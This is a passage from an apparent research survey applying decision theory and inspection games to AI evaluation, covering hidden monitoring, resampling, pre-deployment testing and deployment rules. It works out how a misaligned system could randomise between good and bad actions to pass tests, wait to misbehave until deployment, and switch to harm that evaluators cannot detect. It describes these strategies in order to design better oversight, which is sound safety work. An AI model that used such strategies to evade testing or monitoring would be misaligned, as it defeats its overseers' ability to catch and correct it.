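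In 2004 the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock showed that adding a bet on Sunday turns this weakness into a certain loss. In a version with round numbers, the Sunday bet wins $16 on tails and loses $15 on heads. At each awakening Beauty may take another bet, which wins $11 on heads and loses $10 on tails. If she takes every bet, she loses $4 after heads (−15 + 11) and $4 after tails (16 − 10 − 10).

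A halfer who follows CDT takes every bet, because the bet at each awakening seems to be worth ½ × 11 − ½ × 10 = 0.50. A halfer who follows EDT refuses, because accepting now means accepting twice after tails, and ½ × 11 − ½ × 20 is negative. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) recounts that the philosopher R. A. Briggs made this point in reply to Hitchcock, arguing that his Dutch book works only against someone who is both a halfer and a causal decision theorist. The paper defends halfing on this basis and argues that CDT is unsuitable for Beauty's situation. But a causal thirder also refuses the bets, so Hitchcock's Dutch book does not by itself count against CDT.

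The same method produces a sure loss for EDT with thirding. Suppose the bet at each awakening wins $10 on tails and loses $30 on heads. Over the whole experiment, its expected value is ½ × 20 − ½ × 30 = −5 dollars. An evidential thirder gives tails a probability of 2/3 and also counts the tails winnings twice, so she values the bet at ⅔ × 20 − ⅓ × 30, or about +3.33, and accepts. If she has also taken a Sunday bet that wins $26 on heads and loses $25 on tails, she loses $4 overall on heads and $5 on tails. Neither consistent combination would accept the bet at the awakenings.

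*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends pairing EDT with thirding and similar belief rules, and lists Dutch books and double counting as the objections that lead others to abandon the pairing. A defender can question whether a person who has woken should still care about her average payoff as seen from Sunday. Even if this reply excuses the reasoner, a system that pairs EDT with such a belief rule will still depart from the plan it would have made in advance.

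Dutch books do not single out one rule for beliefs as correct, either. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* cites a 2006 result by Joseph Halpern that Beauty can face a Dutch book even if she is a thirder. The paper argues that being vulnerable to a Dutch book does not show that Beauty is irrational, at least if she is a halfer. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer, 2015) also warns against inferring too much from such cases, because a strange choice can have causes unrelated to the player's beliefs.

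Conitzer proves a stronger result for what he calls additive games, in which the total payoff is the sum of contributions from each awakening. In these games a causal thirder always does as well as the best plan made in advance, while a causal halfer sometimes does worse because the halfer gives too little weight to awakenings in runs with many awakenings. Betting at each awakening is additive, but the one-test game is not, because passing the test has no payoff of its own and its value depends on what the system does after deployment.

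Evidential reasoners face a further problem when their choices are evidence about what they do in similar but not identical situations. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017), Conitzer describes a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem in which EDT leads to a sure loss for both halfers and thirders. His argument requires Beauty to treat her choice as evidence about what she does at points where her information is different but symmetric. This does not contradict the theorem about EDT with double halfing, which assumes that a change in choice applies only within one information set. A language model might well reason as Beauty does here, for instance by assuming that a copy with a slightly different prompt will make the same decision.

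### Prediction without a copy

An agent that follows CDT can also lose money when a predictor replaces the repeated visits. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each and lets the buyer take at most one. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. At most one box can be empty, so a buyer who follows CDT thinks at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more of containing $3. That box seems to be worth at least $1.50, so he buys it. Whichever box he takes contains $3 only a quarter of the time, so he loses 25 cents on average.

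A causal reasoner can avoid some losses of this kind if it suspects that it is a simulation run by the predictor. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) begins with a Newcomb agent who thinks it equally likely that it is the real agent or such a simulation. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the opaque box, which is worth $1,000,000 to the real agent. If it is real, taking one box costs $1,000. CDT therefore favours taking one box by an expected $499,500. As in a test of a copied AI system, the argument works only if the simulated agent cares about what the real one receives.

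Here too, agreement between the two choices can depend on thirding. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor that is right 75% of the time, and model it as tossing a coin. On heads it fills the opaque box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and acts on the result. Thirding gives the agent a probability of 1/3 of being the simulation, and halfing gives 1/4. With $1,000 in the transparent box, an agent using CDT takes one box under either belief. If the transparent box held $400,000, the best plan would still be to take one box, which is worth $750,000 on average, compared with $650,000 for taking both. A causal thirder would also take one box, because 1/3 × $1,000,000 is more than 2/3 × $400,000, but a causal halfer would take both, because 1/4 × $1,000,000 is less than 3/4 × $400,000.

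The method also covers some agents who are similar to the player but not exact copies. In one of the paper's examples, a prisoner's twin faces the same choice twice and tends to decide as she does. The prisoner can model each of the twin's decisions as a poll of three simulated copies of herself, with the twin usually following the majority. Two decisions require six simulations, so under thirding she assigns probability 1/7 to being the real prisoner. More generally, Cooper and colleagues show how to choose beliefs that make the best plan acceptable to CDT whenever the other agent's behaviour varies smoothly with the player's own. If that behaviour jumps, then in some problems no reasonable beliefs make the best plan acceptable.

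### Stable strategies that are far from the best

The converse of these theorems fails: a player may have no reason to leave a strategy that is far worse than the best plan.

The failure can also occur without absentmindedness. In a game from Piccione and Rubinstein, the player chooses left or right, forgets the choice and then has to match it, as in the footballer's penalty. Suppose two lefts are worth 1, two rights are worth 100 and a mismatch is worth nothing. Both matching pairs are stable, so a player who expects to choose left at one point should also choose left at the other. CDT and EDT agree about this, because the two points lie in different information sets and neither theory lets the player change both choices at once. The difference in value between the two stable pairs can be as large as the payoffs allow.

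Absentmindedness adds failures that affect only CDT. Tewolde and colleagues give a game in which the largest payoff, 5, requires the player to take two different actions at successive visits to one information set. The best plan randomises between those actions and is worth 5/4. A player who always takes a third action earns 0 but has no reason to change under CDT with thirding, because changing the action at one visit cannot produce the payoff of 5. Under EDT with double halfing, the player would abandon that strategy, since they can start randomising at both visits, but could still settle on another strategy in the same game that is worth only 1.

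A second test is enough to create this trap in the testing game. Let R = 1 again, and suppose that the evaluator deploys the system only after two good results. The payoff is γ²(1 − 2γ), and the best plan, γ = 1/3, earns 1/27. A system that always takes the bad action earns 0. A causal copy expects no gain from taking the good action once, because it expects the copy in the other test to fail. Always taking the bad action is therefore stable, and the evaluator catches such a system every time, whereas a system following the best plan passes both tests one time in nine.

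An evaluator should not rely on the system staying in this trap. If the system takes the good action with even a small positive probability, one more good result has some chance of leading to deployment, and CDT with thirding favours raising γ until it reaches 1/3. A system that reasons evidentially leaves the trap directly. An evaluator may therefore need to know both how a system reasons and what strategy it started with to predict what it will do.

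### How language models answer decision problems

The main systematic evidence on how language models reason about such problems comes from DTBench, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research's set of 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. Oesterheld wrote most of the questions, according to Epoch AI, which publishes benchmark results. 407 of them have objectively correct answers and test whether a model understands the theories. The other 130 have no agreed answer, and ask what the agent should do or otherwise probe the model's attitudes.

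DTBench's developers report that models that score better on the factual questions also tend to prefer the evidential answers to the causal ones. The correlation is about 0.8 across all the models they compared, and it is much stronger among Anthropic's models than among OpenAI's. The cause is unknown. More capable models may find the evidential arguments more convincing, or they may have learned more from online communities where those arguments are popular.

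Agreement with EDT on this benchmark does not show which theory a model follows. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which uses DTBench to evaluate trained models, explains that an answer may agree with both theories or with neither. Most of the questions also fail to distinguish EDT from updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to follow the policy it would have chosen in advance. When researchers ask explicitly, recent models usually say they prefer updateless theory or its close relative, functional decision theory. In the one-test game, a misaligned system that really followed updateless theory would choose γ = 1/4 whatever it believed about its location, while an evidential system would choose 1/4 or 0.22, depending on those beliefs.

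Some attitude questions measure something else. A comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, an article about an Anthropic model, gives an example in which an AI assistant notices that a program will train an agent to behave more as CDT recommends, and the model must say whether the assistant has to warn the programmer. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. This counts as a causal answer, but a model could give it without accepting CDT.

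There is less evidence about models' beliefs. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes an informal test from early 2026 in which the leading models all took one box in Newcomb's problem and gave the thirder's answer to Sleeping Beauty. If the models follow EDT, their thirder answer would give them the pairing that counts long runs twice. But they also chose to smoke in a problem where smoking is a sign of a disease without causing it, contrary to the textbook version of EDT. The author calls the test exploratory and says that a rigorous version would need thousands of runs per model.

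Training and wording can both change a model's answers. In one experiment, researchers used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.6 in prisoner's dilemmas against a twin, and it became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. In an informal test, Claude Fable took both boxes by default but only one when the prompt told it to set aside what most philosophers think. An evaluator who measures a system's decision theory once cannot assume the result will hold after further training or in a differently worded task.

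These studies record what models say about hypothetical problems. They do not measure how often a model takes the bad action when it cannot tell a test from deployment. A model that endorses a theory in conversation may not apply it when it acts. The evidence makes simple causal reasoning a poor default assumption for the most capable models, but it is not enough for an evaluator to choose a row of the table.

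## Hidden monitoring, resampling and testing compared as games

An evaluator has three main ways to leave an untrusted system unsure whether its present action counts. The evaluator can monitor some of the system's real work without announcing when, resample by drawing several answers to one input and using only one, or run tests that look like real use. Modeled as a game, hidden monitoring needs only a chance move that the system does not see. Resampling and testing make the system absentminded, meaning that it can face the same decision more than once in a single play of the game without being able to tell the occasions apart.

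### Hidden monitoring

In hidden monitoring, chance or an inspector first decides whether to watch, and the system then acts without knowing the decision. Like the bettor who never saw the coin, the system has perfect recall but cannot distinguish its two decision points, one watched and one unwatched. The scheme works even if the system remembers every earlier job and inspection, as long as it cannot tell whether anyone is watching now.

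Game theorists call this an inspection game. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, dates the first serious attempts to the early 1960s, when the US government commissioned studies of arms-control inspections. In the simplest version, the bad action gains B if nobody is watching and loses L if someone is, while the good action is worth 0. If the inspector watches with probability p, the bad action is worth

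(1 − p)B − pL = B − p(B + L).

The expected gain from the bad action falls to zero when the inspector watches with probability p = B/(B + L), and it is negative at any higher probability. If B = 3, the inspector has to watch three quarters of the time when L = 1, but only a tenth of the time when L = 27. Avenhaus derives the same threshold for a state that is tempted to break a treaty.

Strictly, the threshold applies to the chance of getting caught. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) adds a probability λ that an inspection catches the violator, so the condition becomes λp ≥ B/(B + L). With B = 3 and L = 1, the threshold is 0.75, so an inspector who misses 30% of violations cannot deter them even by inspecting every time. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they make good behaviour less worthwhile. In Avenhaus's model, if an inspection of a well-behaved party raises a false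 alarm with probability α, and the party loses c when it does, the chance of detection has to exceed (B + αc)/(B + L).

Since the system has perfect recall, it gains nothing by randomising against a fixed inspection rate. Its payoff, (1 − γ)[B − p(B + L)], is linear in γ.

Avenhaus applies the theory to ticket checks on Munich's public transport. A passenger has no reason to dodge the fare once the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine, and Munich's figures came close to this. In the model's equilibrium, the fines also pay for the inspectors. In 1997, however, the city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half the cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare-dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check tickets.

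### An inspector who also chooses

If the inspector is a player who pays for each inspection, neither side can settle on a pure strategy. An inspector who expected good behaviour would stop inspecting, and the other side would then misbehave. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes an equilibrium in which the inspection rate depends only on the offender's payoffs. The offence rate depends only on the inspector's payoffs and equals the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for catching an offender. A heavier penalty therefore leads to fewer inspections and leaves the offence rate unchanged.

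Ishikawa and Fontanari also simulate finite populations whose members copy more successful peers. In these simulations, high penalties do suppress crime, but so do penalties only slightly above the gain from crime, while penalties in between work worst. These results depend on many separate offenders imitating one another, so they may not apply to copies of one system that already share a strategy.

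An inspector can do better by announcing a random schedule and keeping to it, which *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls leadership. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves that this commitment makes the other side act legally as long as inspections remain, even though the inspector would have used the same schedule without the commitment.

Von Stengel's model also covers a player who sees and remembers past inspections, which can weaken monitoring. Suppose the inspector has one inspection for two days, and the player gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 1 from a detected one. The single-day threshold would be 1/2, but in equilibrium the inspector inspects on the first day with probability only 1/3. Violating on that day is then worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Waiting is worth the same, because with probability 1/3 the player sees the inspector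 use up the inspection and can violate safely the next day. If inspections were hidden, the inspector could choose either day with equal probability, and the expected gain from a violation would be zero even for a player with perfect recall.

### When the only sanction is withdrawal from use

The loss L assumes that someone can impose a penalty. If the evaluator can only stop using the system, a system caught misbehaving loses what it would have gained by behaving well and staying in use. *A quantum extension to inspection game* (2015) describes an employer in this position, who can withhold a wage w from a worker caught shirking but cannot impose a fine. If the worker values the effort saved by shirking at g, the employer has to inspect with probability g/w.

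For an AI system, let V be the value of being used and acting well, and R the gain from an unwatched bad action. Suppose that the evaluator blocks any bad action it sees and withdraws the system, which then gets 0. The bad action is worth (1 − p)R and the good one V, so the bad action stops paying once

p ≥ 1 − V/R.

With R = 3 and V = 1, the evaluator must watch two thirds of the time. As V approaches 0, it must watch almost all the time. In the testing game V is −1, so no inspection rate can deter the misaligned system, because the bad action is worth at least 0 even if the evaluator always watches. The evaluator still catches the system with probability p.

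Chen and colleagues derive the same condition for a system that faces an unknown number of tests. Each episode is real with some fixed probability, and otherwise it is a test that the system must pass to continue. The system does better by behaving well if V exceeds R times the probability that the current episode is real.

An evaluator may also discover a bad action too late to undo it. The system then keeps R and loses only its future use. If that future use is worth F, the threshold is (R − V)/F, and the evaluator can deter the system only if F is at least R − V. Similarly, Ishikawa and Fontanari's offenders keep their gain when caught but incur a penalty, so their threshold is the gain divided by the penalty. Even if a misaligned system dislikes acting well, it may value its future use highly because it may get a chance to misbehave later. Resampling and testing rely on a similar motive,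 in which one copy takes the good action so that another copy's bad action will take effect.

### Resampling

In resampling, the evaluator draws k answers from the same context, each starting from the same state without access to the others. Whether the evaluator runs the draws at the same time or one after another with a reset in between, a game tree places them in sequence on each path, all in a single information set. If we treat the system as one player, it passes through this set k times, so it is absentminded.

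Suppose that the evaluator picks one draw at random and uses it only if it judges the other k − 1 to be good. Whichever draw it picks, the others are all good with probability γ^(k−1). The chosen answer then gains R with probability 1 − γ and costs 1 with probability γ. The system's expected payoff is therefore

γ^(k−1) × [(1 − γ)R − γ] = γ^(k−1) × [R − (R + 1)γ].

If the system is deployed only after good results in all N tests, the payoff is γ^N × [R − (R + 1)γ]. The two expressions are the same when N = k − 1, so drawing two answers and checking one gives the system the same problem as the one-test game. With R = 3, its best choice is again γ = 3/8.

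The equivalence covers the plan made in advance, but beliefs on the spot can differ. An evaluator that stops testing after a bad result produces some runs with fewer visits to the information set than others, which is why thirding and double halfing disagree in the one-test game. If the evaluator always makes all k draws, every run contains k visits. Both rules then give each draw a probability of 1/k of being the one in use. With k = 2 and R = 1, the good action at a single draw is better by

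½(1 − 2γ) − ½ × 2γ = ½(1 − 4γ),

which is zero at the planned value of γ = 1/4. CDT and EDT both accept this plan under either belief rule, whereas in the one-test game two of the four combinations rejected it. The evaluator therefore needs to know less about how the system reasons. It could get the same advantage in testing by letting a system that fails continue through the remaining tests and a simulated deployment.

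The two schemes also require different work from the evaluator. Kovařík and colleagues consider a coding assistant that takes 1,000 tests and then does 10,000 real tasks. The number of tasks multiplies the system's payoff from deployment but does not change its best γ, so one set of tests covers all of them. Resampling each of the 10,000 answers 1,000 times would require 10 million extra answers. But resampling uses the real input, so the evaluator does not have to invent a convincing test. Every copy gets the same cues, although copies might use them to coordinate.

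### Testing before deployment

Testing puts decisions from different times in one information set. The evaluator has to hide both whether the present task is real and whether the system has already taken a test. In hidden monitoring, every job is real, and the evaluator only has to make watched jobs look like unwatched ones.

The evaluator doesn't need the system to forget earlier episodes if the number of tests is random. Chen and colleagues let the system count its episodes while chance decides which one is real. Suppose the evaluator draws a number of tests from zero to nine, each equally likely, and deploys the system only if it passes them all. A misaligned system does best to take the bad action in the first episode, because each episode it waits adds to the risk that it will take the good action in deployment and doesn't improve its chance of misbehaving there. Nine times out of ten,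 the first episode is a test and the evaluator catches the system. This version is closer to hidden monitoring because the system has perfect recall and gains nothing by randomising. It works only if the evaluator is committed to deploying an untested system whenever it draws a zero.

In both testing and resampling, the evaluator also has to recognise a bad action when it sees one. Suppose that it does so with probability λ and checks one answer, either in a test or in a second draw. The system's payoff is then

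[1 − λ(1 − γ)] × [R − (R + 1)γ].

If λ is at most (R + 1)/(2R + 1), the best choice is γ = 0. With R = 3, the limit is 4/7, so an evaluator that recognises half of all bad answers faces a system that always takes the bad action and goes undetected half the time. Kovařík and colleagues also consider a system with a third option that the evaluator cannot tell from good behaviour, but that serves the system's aims less well than open misbehaviour. A misaligned system would then never take the truly good action, however many tests it faced.

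The table compares the three schemes in their basic forms, with a fixed inspection rate and a fixed number of tests.

| | Hidden monitoring | Resampling k answers | N tests before deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the evaluator must hide | Whether it is watching this job | The other draws, and which answer it will use | Whether the task is real, and any earlier tests |
| Is forgetting needed? | No | Yes for the system as one player, but separate draws provide it automatically | Yes |
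| Does the system gain by randomising? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sanction | A penalty, or withdrawal from use | The evaluator discards the answer | The evaluator does not deploy the system |
| Highest power of γ in the payoff | 1 | k | N + 1 |

### The payoff as a polynomial

The last row of the table follows from a general rule. The probability of any path through a game tree is the product of the probabilities of the moves along it. The expected payoff is the sum of every path's probability times its payoff, so it is a polynomial in the system's action probabilities. The degree of this polynomial is at most the largest number of decisions the system can make on one path (Tewolde et al., 2023).

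The rule also covers combinations of the schemes. In an example that Tewolde and colleagues give in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, the evaluator runs a test with probability 4/5, runs a second with the same probability if the system passes, and then deploys the system if it has passed every test. With R = 10 and the other payoffs of the testing game, the system's payoff is

(10 − 11γ)(0.2 + 0.16γ + 0.64γ²) = 2 − 0.6γ + 4.64γ² − 7.04γ³.

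A system that always takes the bad action (γ = 0) earns 2. As γ rises, the payoff first dips to about 1.98 and then climbs to its maximum of about 2.06 at γ = 0.36. A system that considers only small changes could therefore stay at γ = 0. If tests and deployment include several kinds of task that the system can tell apart, each kind has its own information set and adds its own probabilities to the polynomial. The system may then always behave well on one kind of task to reach deployment and misbehave on another.

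## Indistinguishable tests under a fixed deployment rule

So far, the evaluator in the testing game has followed a given rule, usually to deploy if and only if the results are good. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen ask which rule the evaluator should choose if it can announce one in advance and everyone can rely on it to follow that rule. Economists call this commitment. Depending on the payoffs, the best rule either prevents nearly all misaligned systems from being deployed, or allows them to be deployed under conditions that make them behave well often enough to be worth using.

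Their 2024 version seems to be the latest. Petersen lists only that version on a personal web page, and *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) still cites it.

### The delegation model

The evaluator first chooses and announces the number of tests, N, and a rule that gives a probability of deployment for every possible list of test results. Chance then makes the system misaligned with probability π and aligned otherwise, and only the system learns which it is. The system takes the N tests, and the evaluator applies the rule. If deployed, the system acts once more, this time with real effects.

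The payoffs are the same as in the one-test game. The evaluator gains G from a good action in deployment, and the misaligned system gains R from a bad one.

The system knows the number of tests and the rule, but not which occasion it is facing. All N + 1 occasions are therefore in one information set, and the system takes the good action with the same probability γ on each. Chen and colleagues consider only systems whose choice when they act agrees with the planning-stage optimum, as it can with CDT and thirding or with EDT and double halfing.

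The evaluator can recognise a good action once the system has taken it, but cannot identify one beforehand. Otherwise the evaluator could do the task itself and would have no reason to delegate.

### The best reply when one bad test bars deployment

Take the strictest rule first, under which the evaluator deploys only if every test result is good. An aligned system always takes the good action and always passes. A misaligned system has the payoff already given for N tests, so it maximises

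γ^N × [R − (R + 1)γ].

The slope of this expression is γ^(N−1) × [NR − (N + 1)(R + 1)γ], which is positive for small γ and negative for large γ. It is zero at

γ = NR / ((N + 1)(R + 1)).

The formula is a product of two fractions. R/(R + 1) is the system's break-even point, the value of γ at which deployment is worth nothing to it. N/(N + 1) is the share of tests among the occasions in a full run. As this share grows, the system moves closer to its break-even point but never reaches it.

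With R = 1, the system takes the good action 25% of the time when there is one test, 37.5% when there are three, and 45% when there are ten. But its chance of passing every test falls from 25% to about 5% and then to under 0.04%.

### Screening

The pass rate falls because the misaligned system sometimes takes the bad action in a test, which lets the evaluator catch it. This is the screening effect. An extra test makes the system more careful, which helps it pass, but also gives the evaluator another independent chance to catch it. Chen and colleagues prove that the second effect is always larger, so each added test lowers the chance that a misaligned system passes.

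The best-reply formula shows how fast. The chance of passing is

[N/(N + 1)]^N × [R/(R + 1)]^N.

The first factor starts at 1/2 and never falls below about 0.37, so nearly all the improvement comes from the second. Each new test roughly halves the pass rate when R = 1 but removes only about 1% of it when R = 99. To bring the chance of passing below 1%, the evaluator needs 6 tests when R = 1, 35 when R = 9 and 359 when R = 99.

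Suppose the prior chance of misalignment is 0.8 and R = 1. Three good results lower it to about 17%, and ten lower it to about 0.15%. As N grows, the evaluator's payoff approaches the perfect screening payoff, (1 − π)G, which the evaluator would get if it knew the system's type and deployed only aligned systems.

The model assumes that an aligned system never makes mistakes, which matters a great deal when R is large. A misaligned system with R = 99 takes the good action almost 99% of the time. An aligned system that makes an honest mistake in 1% of tests behaves almost identically, and it would pass all 359 tests less than 3% of the time. A rule strict enough to stop the misaligned system would therefore reject nearly every such aligned system. When a misaligned system has this much to gain from misbehaving, strict screening works only if aligned systems make very few mistakes.

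### Disciplining, and when it is worth more

A misaligned system that knew it was deployed would always take the bad action. Because the system cannot tell deployment from a test, it takes the good action with probability γ in both. This disciplining effect can make even a misaligned system worth using.

The evaluator gains from a deployed misaligned system only if γG > 1 − γ, or equivalently γ > 1/(G + 1). The system accepts deployment only if γ ≤ R/(R + 1). Some value of γ gives both a positive payoff if and only if R/(R + 1) > 1/(G + 1), which simplifies to R > 1/G.

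If R is at most 1/G, the evaluator can do no better than to keep misaligned systems out. When R = 1/4 and G = 2, for example, the system would take the good action at most a fifth of the time, and the evaluator needs at least a third. If R is greater than 1/G, the evaluator would rather deploy the misaligned system at the highest γ that the system will accept. Its payoff is then

(1 − π)G + π × [RG/(R + 1) − 1/(R + 1)],

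which Chen and colleagues call the maximal disciplining payoff.

A larger R favours deployment because R measures what the system gains from a bad action, not the damage the action does, and a system with more to gain will accept behaving well more often for a chance to act badly. G accounts for the damage. If one bad action does a hundred times as much harm as one good action does good, then G = 0.01, and the evaluator needs the system to take the good action more than 99% of the time. Only a system with R above 100 would accept that, so the evaluator will usually want to screen when the possible harm is severe.

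Now let R = 1, G = 2 and π = 0.8. Deploying without a test is worth 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 = −0.4 to the evaluator, so it would rather not deploy. Perfect screening, which identifies and rejects every misaligned system, is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Under maximal disciplining, a misaligned system takes the good action half the time, so the evaluator also earns an average of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.5 from each one. Systems are misaligned in 80% of cases, so the total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, twice the value of perfect screening.

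The strict rule cannot achieve this, because it almost never deploys a misaligned system. With three tests, its payoff is about 0.405, slightly more than that of perfect screening, because the few misaligned systems that get through behave well 37.5% of the time, more than the one-third the evaluator needs for deployment to be worthwhile. With more tests, the payoff falls back towards 0.4. An undated seminar abstract on OxTalks, the University of Oxford's listing of talks, appears to describe another version of the paper. It states the general result that an evaluator with commitment can beat its full-information payoff with a finite number of tests.

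### Deploying above a cutoff

To benefit from disciplining, the evaluator has to tolerate some bad results. Chen and colleagues propose a rule that deploys the system if the share of good tests is at least some cutoff c. With many tests, the observed share is almost certain to be close to γ, so the system is almost never deployed if it sets γ below c and almost always deployed if it sets γ a little above c. As long as c is below R/(R + 1), the system does best by setting γ just above c. The evaluator therefore sets c slightly below R/(R + 1), and its payoff approaches the maximal disciplining payoff as N grows.

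Convergence to the limit is slow. Chen and colleagues prove the result in the limit, and the figures below apply their payoffs to finite numbers of tests. With R = 1, G = 2, π = 0.8, a hundred tests and a cutoff of 42, the system's best γ is about 0.43. It then passes 59% of the time, and the evaluator earns about 0.53. The system could pass 95% of the time by raising γ to 0.5, but deployment would then be worth nothing to it. When the cutoff is near the break-even point, the system has so little to gain from deployment that it does better to risk failing than to behave better.

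If the evaluator can commit to a deployment rule, the random number of tests described earlier is faster and doesn't require the system to forget anything. When every number was equally likely, the misaligned system misbehaved at once. To get it to behave, the evaluator instead makes each number (R + 1)/R times as likely as the one before (twice as likely when R = 1).

A system that counts its episodes is then indifferent about when to misbehave. If it waits one more episode, its bad action is twice as likely to happen in deployment, but it may already have been deployed and missed its chance by taking a good action there. These two effects cancel. A slightly steeper schedule makes the system strictly prefer to wait until the last possible episode. It therefore takes the bad action only when the evaluator has drawn the maximum number of tests, which happens about half the time.

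| Number of tests (the maximum, in the last column) | All results must be good | Best cutoff on the number of good results | Random number of tests, with memory intact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

The table gives the evaluator's expected payoff. An evaluator with full commitment gains little from forgetting in this example. But that commitment is hard to keep under the random scheme, because an evaluator that draws the maximum must deploy a system that is certain to misbehave if it is misaligned. Forgetting becomes valuable when the evaluator would break the commitment.

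### A coding assistant with 1,000 tests

The strict rule applies to the coding assistant in Kovařík and colleagues' example, which has 1,000 tests and 10,000 real tasks. The assistant can write secure code or code with security vulnerabilities, and the company deploys it only if the tests reveal no vulnerability. The company initially believes there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned.

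They start with a naive argument for the assistant's safety. Suppose a misaligned assistant writes vulnerable code 1% of the time, whatever the circumstances. It would pass all 1,000 tests less than once in 20,000 attempts, so a clean record would almost prove that the assistant is aligned.

A strategic assistant chooses its own rate. Kovařík and colleagues give it 1 for each vulnerability in deployment and some smaller payoff u for each piece of secure code. The testing game's payoffs correspond to u = −1/R, and the best reply becomes

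γ = N/(N + 1) × 1/(1 − u).

In the main example u is 0, so the assistant is indifferent between writing secure code in deployment and not being deployed. It writes secure code with probability 1,000/1,001, so it passes all the tests about 37% of the time. If it passes, it then introduces about 10 vulnerabilities on average. Passing every test lowers the company's estimate of the probability that the assistant is misaligned from 50% to about 27%, still far above 1 in 20,000.

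Screening stays imperfect here because the assistant gives up nothing by behaving well. In the testing game, the pass rate shrinks towards zero as the number of tests grows, because the system's probability of behaving well never exceeds its break-even point, R/(R + 1), which leaves a fixed minimum rate of misbehaviour. With u = 0, the break-even point is 1, so the assistant can become ever more careful as tests are added, and its pass rate settles at about 37%. More tests still help, because with 10,000 of them the assistant would pass just as often but then introduce about one vulnerability instead of ten.

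Small changes in u alter the picture completely:

| Payoff from secure code, u | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Average vulnerabilities in 10,000 uses, if it passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.01 | About 1 in 57,000 | 109 |
| 0 | 37% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0 |

An evaluator is unlikely to know u this precisely, but it can bound the expected number of vulnerabilities from a misaligned assistant without knowing u. Before testing, that number is 10,000 × γ^N × (1 − γ), which is highest at γ = N/(N + 1), the value the indifferent assistant chooses. With 1,000 tests, the maximum is about 3.7. No misaligned assistant can exceed that average, whatever its goals or reasoning, provided that it uses the same γ throughout and the company recognises every vulnerability in the tests. Doubling the number of tests roughly halves the maximum. This bound is more robust than the pass rates, which all depend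 on guesses about the system's motives.

### Systems that prefer complying

The last row of the table is an instance of a general result. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues drop the assumption that a misaligned system would rather stay out of use than behave well, and let the good action be worth L to the system, where 0 < L < R. Under the strict rule, the system's best reply is N/(N + 1) × R/(R − L), or 1 if this exceeds 1.

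The system always behaves well once N is at least R/L − 1. If misbehaviour is worth at most twice as much as compliance, one test is enough. If it is worth a hundred times as much, as in the coding example with u = 0.01, the evaluator needs 99 tests. Both types of system then pass every test, so the evaluator can no longer tell them apart from the results. It gets G from either type, so it does not need to know which one it has.

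This case may well be the more realistic one, since a system benefits from complying if it values being used in the future, or if it can pursue other aims while doing its job properly. But the system behaves well only because it is unsure whether it is in deployment. It is still misaligned, and would take the bad action if it became sure that it was.

### Harm that the evaluator cannot recognise

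All these results assume that the evaluator recognises every bad action in a test. Chen and colleagues describe this assumption as potentially critical for real applications, and the main objection to the scheme concerns it. If the assumption fails, the damage depends on whether the evaluator misses bad actions at random or cannot recognise some kind of harm at all.

More tests can make up for random oversights. In the earlier example with R = 3, an evaluator that recognises half of all bad actions and runs only one test lets the misaligned system through half the time. With ten tests, the system has to be more careful and gets through about 10% of the time, and with twenty, less than 3%.

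No number of tests is enough if the evaluator cannot tell a harmful action from good behaviour, as with the third option that Kovařík and colleagues give the system. For the coding assistant, such an action might be inserting a flaw too subtle for any reviewer to find, or one that a reviewer would take for an honest mistake.

Suppose that open misbehaviour is worth 10 to the system in deployment and hidden harm is worth 1. The system then faces the same problem as one that prefers complying, except that hidden harm replaces the good action. With one test, it misbehaves openly often enough to fail 44% of the time. With five tests, it fails 32% of the time. With nine or more, it does hidden harm at every opportunity and never fails. Adding tests makes the evaluator less likely to catch the system, because it pushes the system from open misbehaviour to hidden harm, which the tests can't detect.

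The objection is weaker if the system values hidden harm less than not being deployed. The system then accepts deployment only for the chance to misbehave openly, and enough tests will expose it. The danger lies in tasks where a system can do something worthwhile for its own ends without anyone noticing. Kovařík and colleagues warn against concluding from their model that a large enough test set can reduce the harm from a misaligned system to any desired level.

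Chen and colleagues therefore limit the scheme to tasks that meet three conditions. The evaluator must be able to simulate the task convincingly, the action must matter only in deployment, and the evaluator must be able to judge the result in a test. Their example of work that is easy to judge, a proof of an important mathematical conjecture, does not fit the second condition well, because a proof written during a test is as useful as one written in deployment. Long projects that require planning are among the most valuable uses of AI, but they are hard to simulate and grade. Chen and colleagues suspect a general trade-off between the value of a task and the ease of judging it.

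The tests must also cover every kind of task the system can tell apart. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that the evaluator tests in the city, on the motorway and in bad weather. If the car misbehaves only on the motorway, the city tests won't reveal it.

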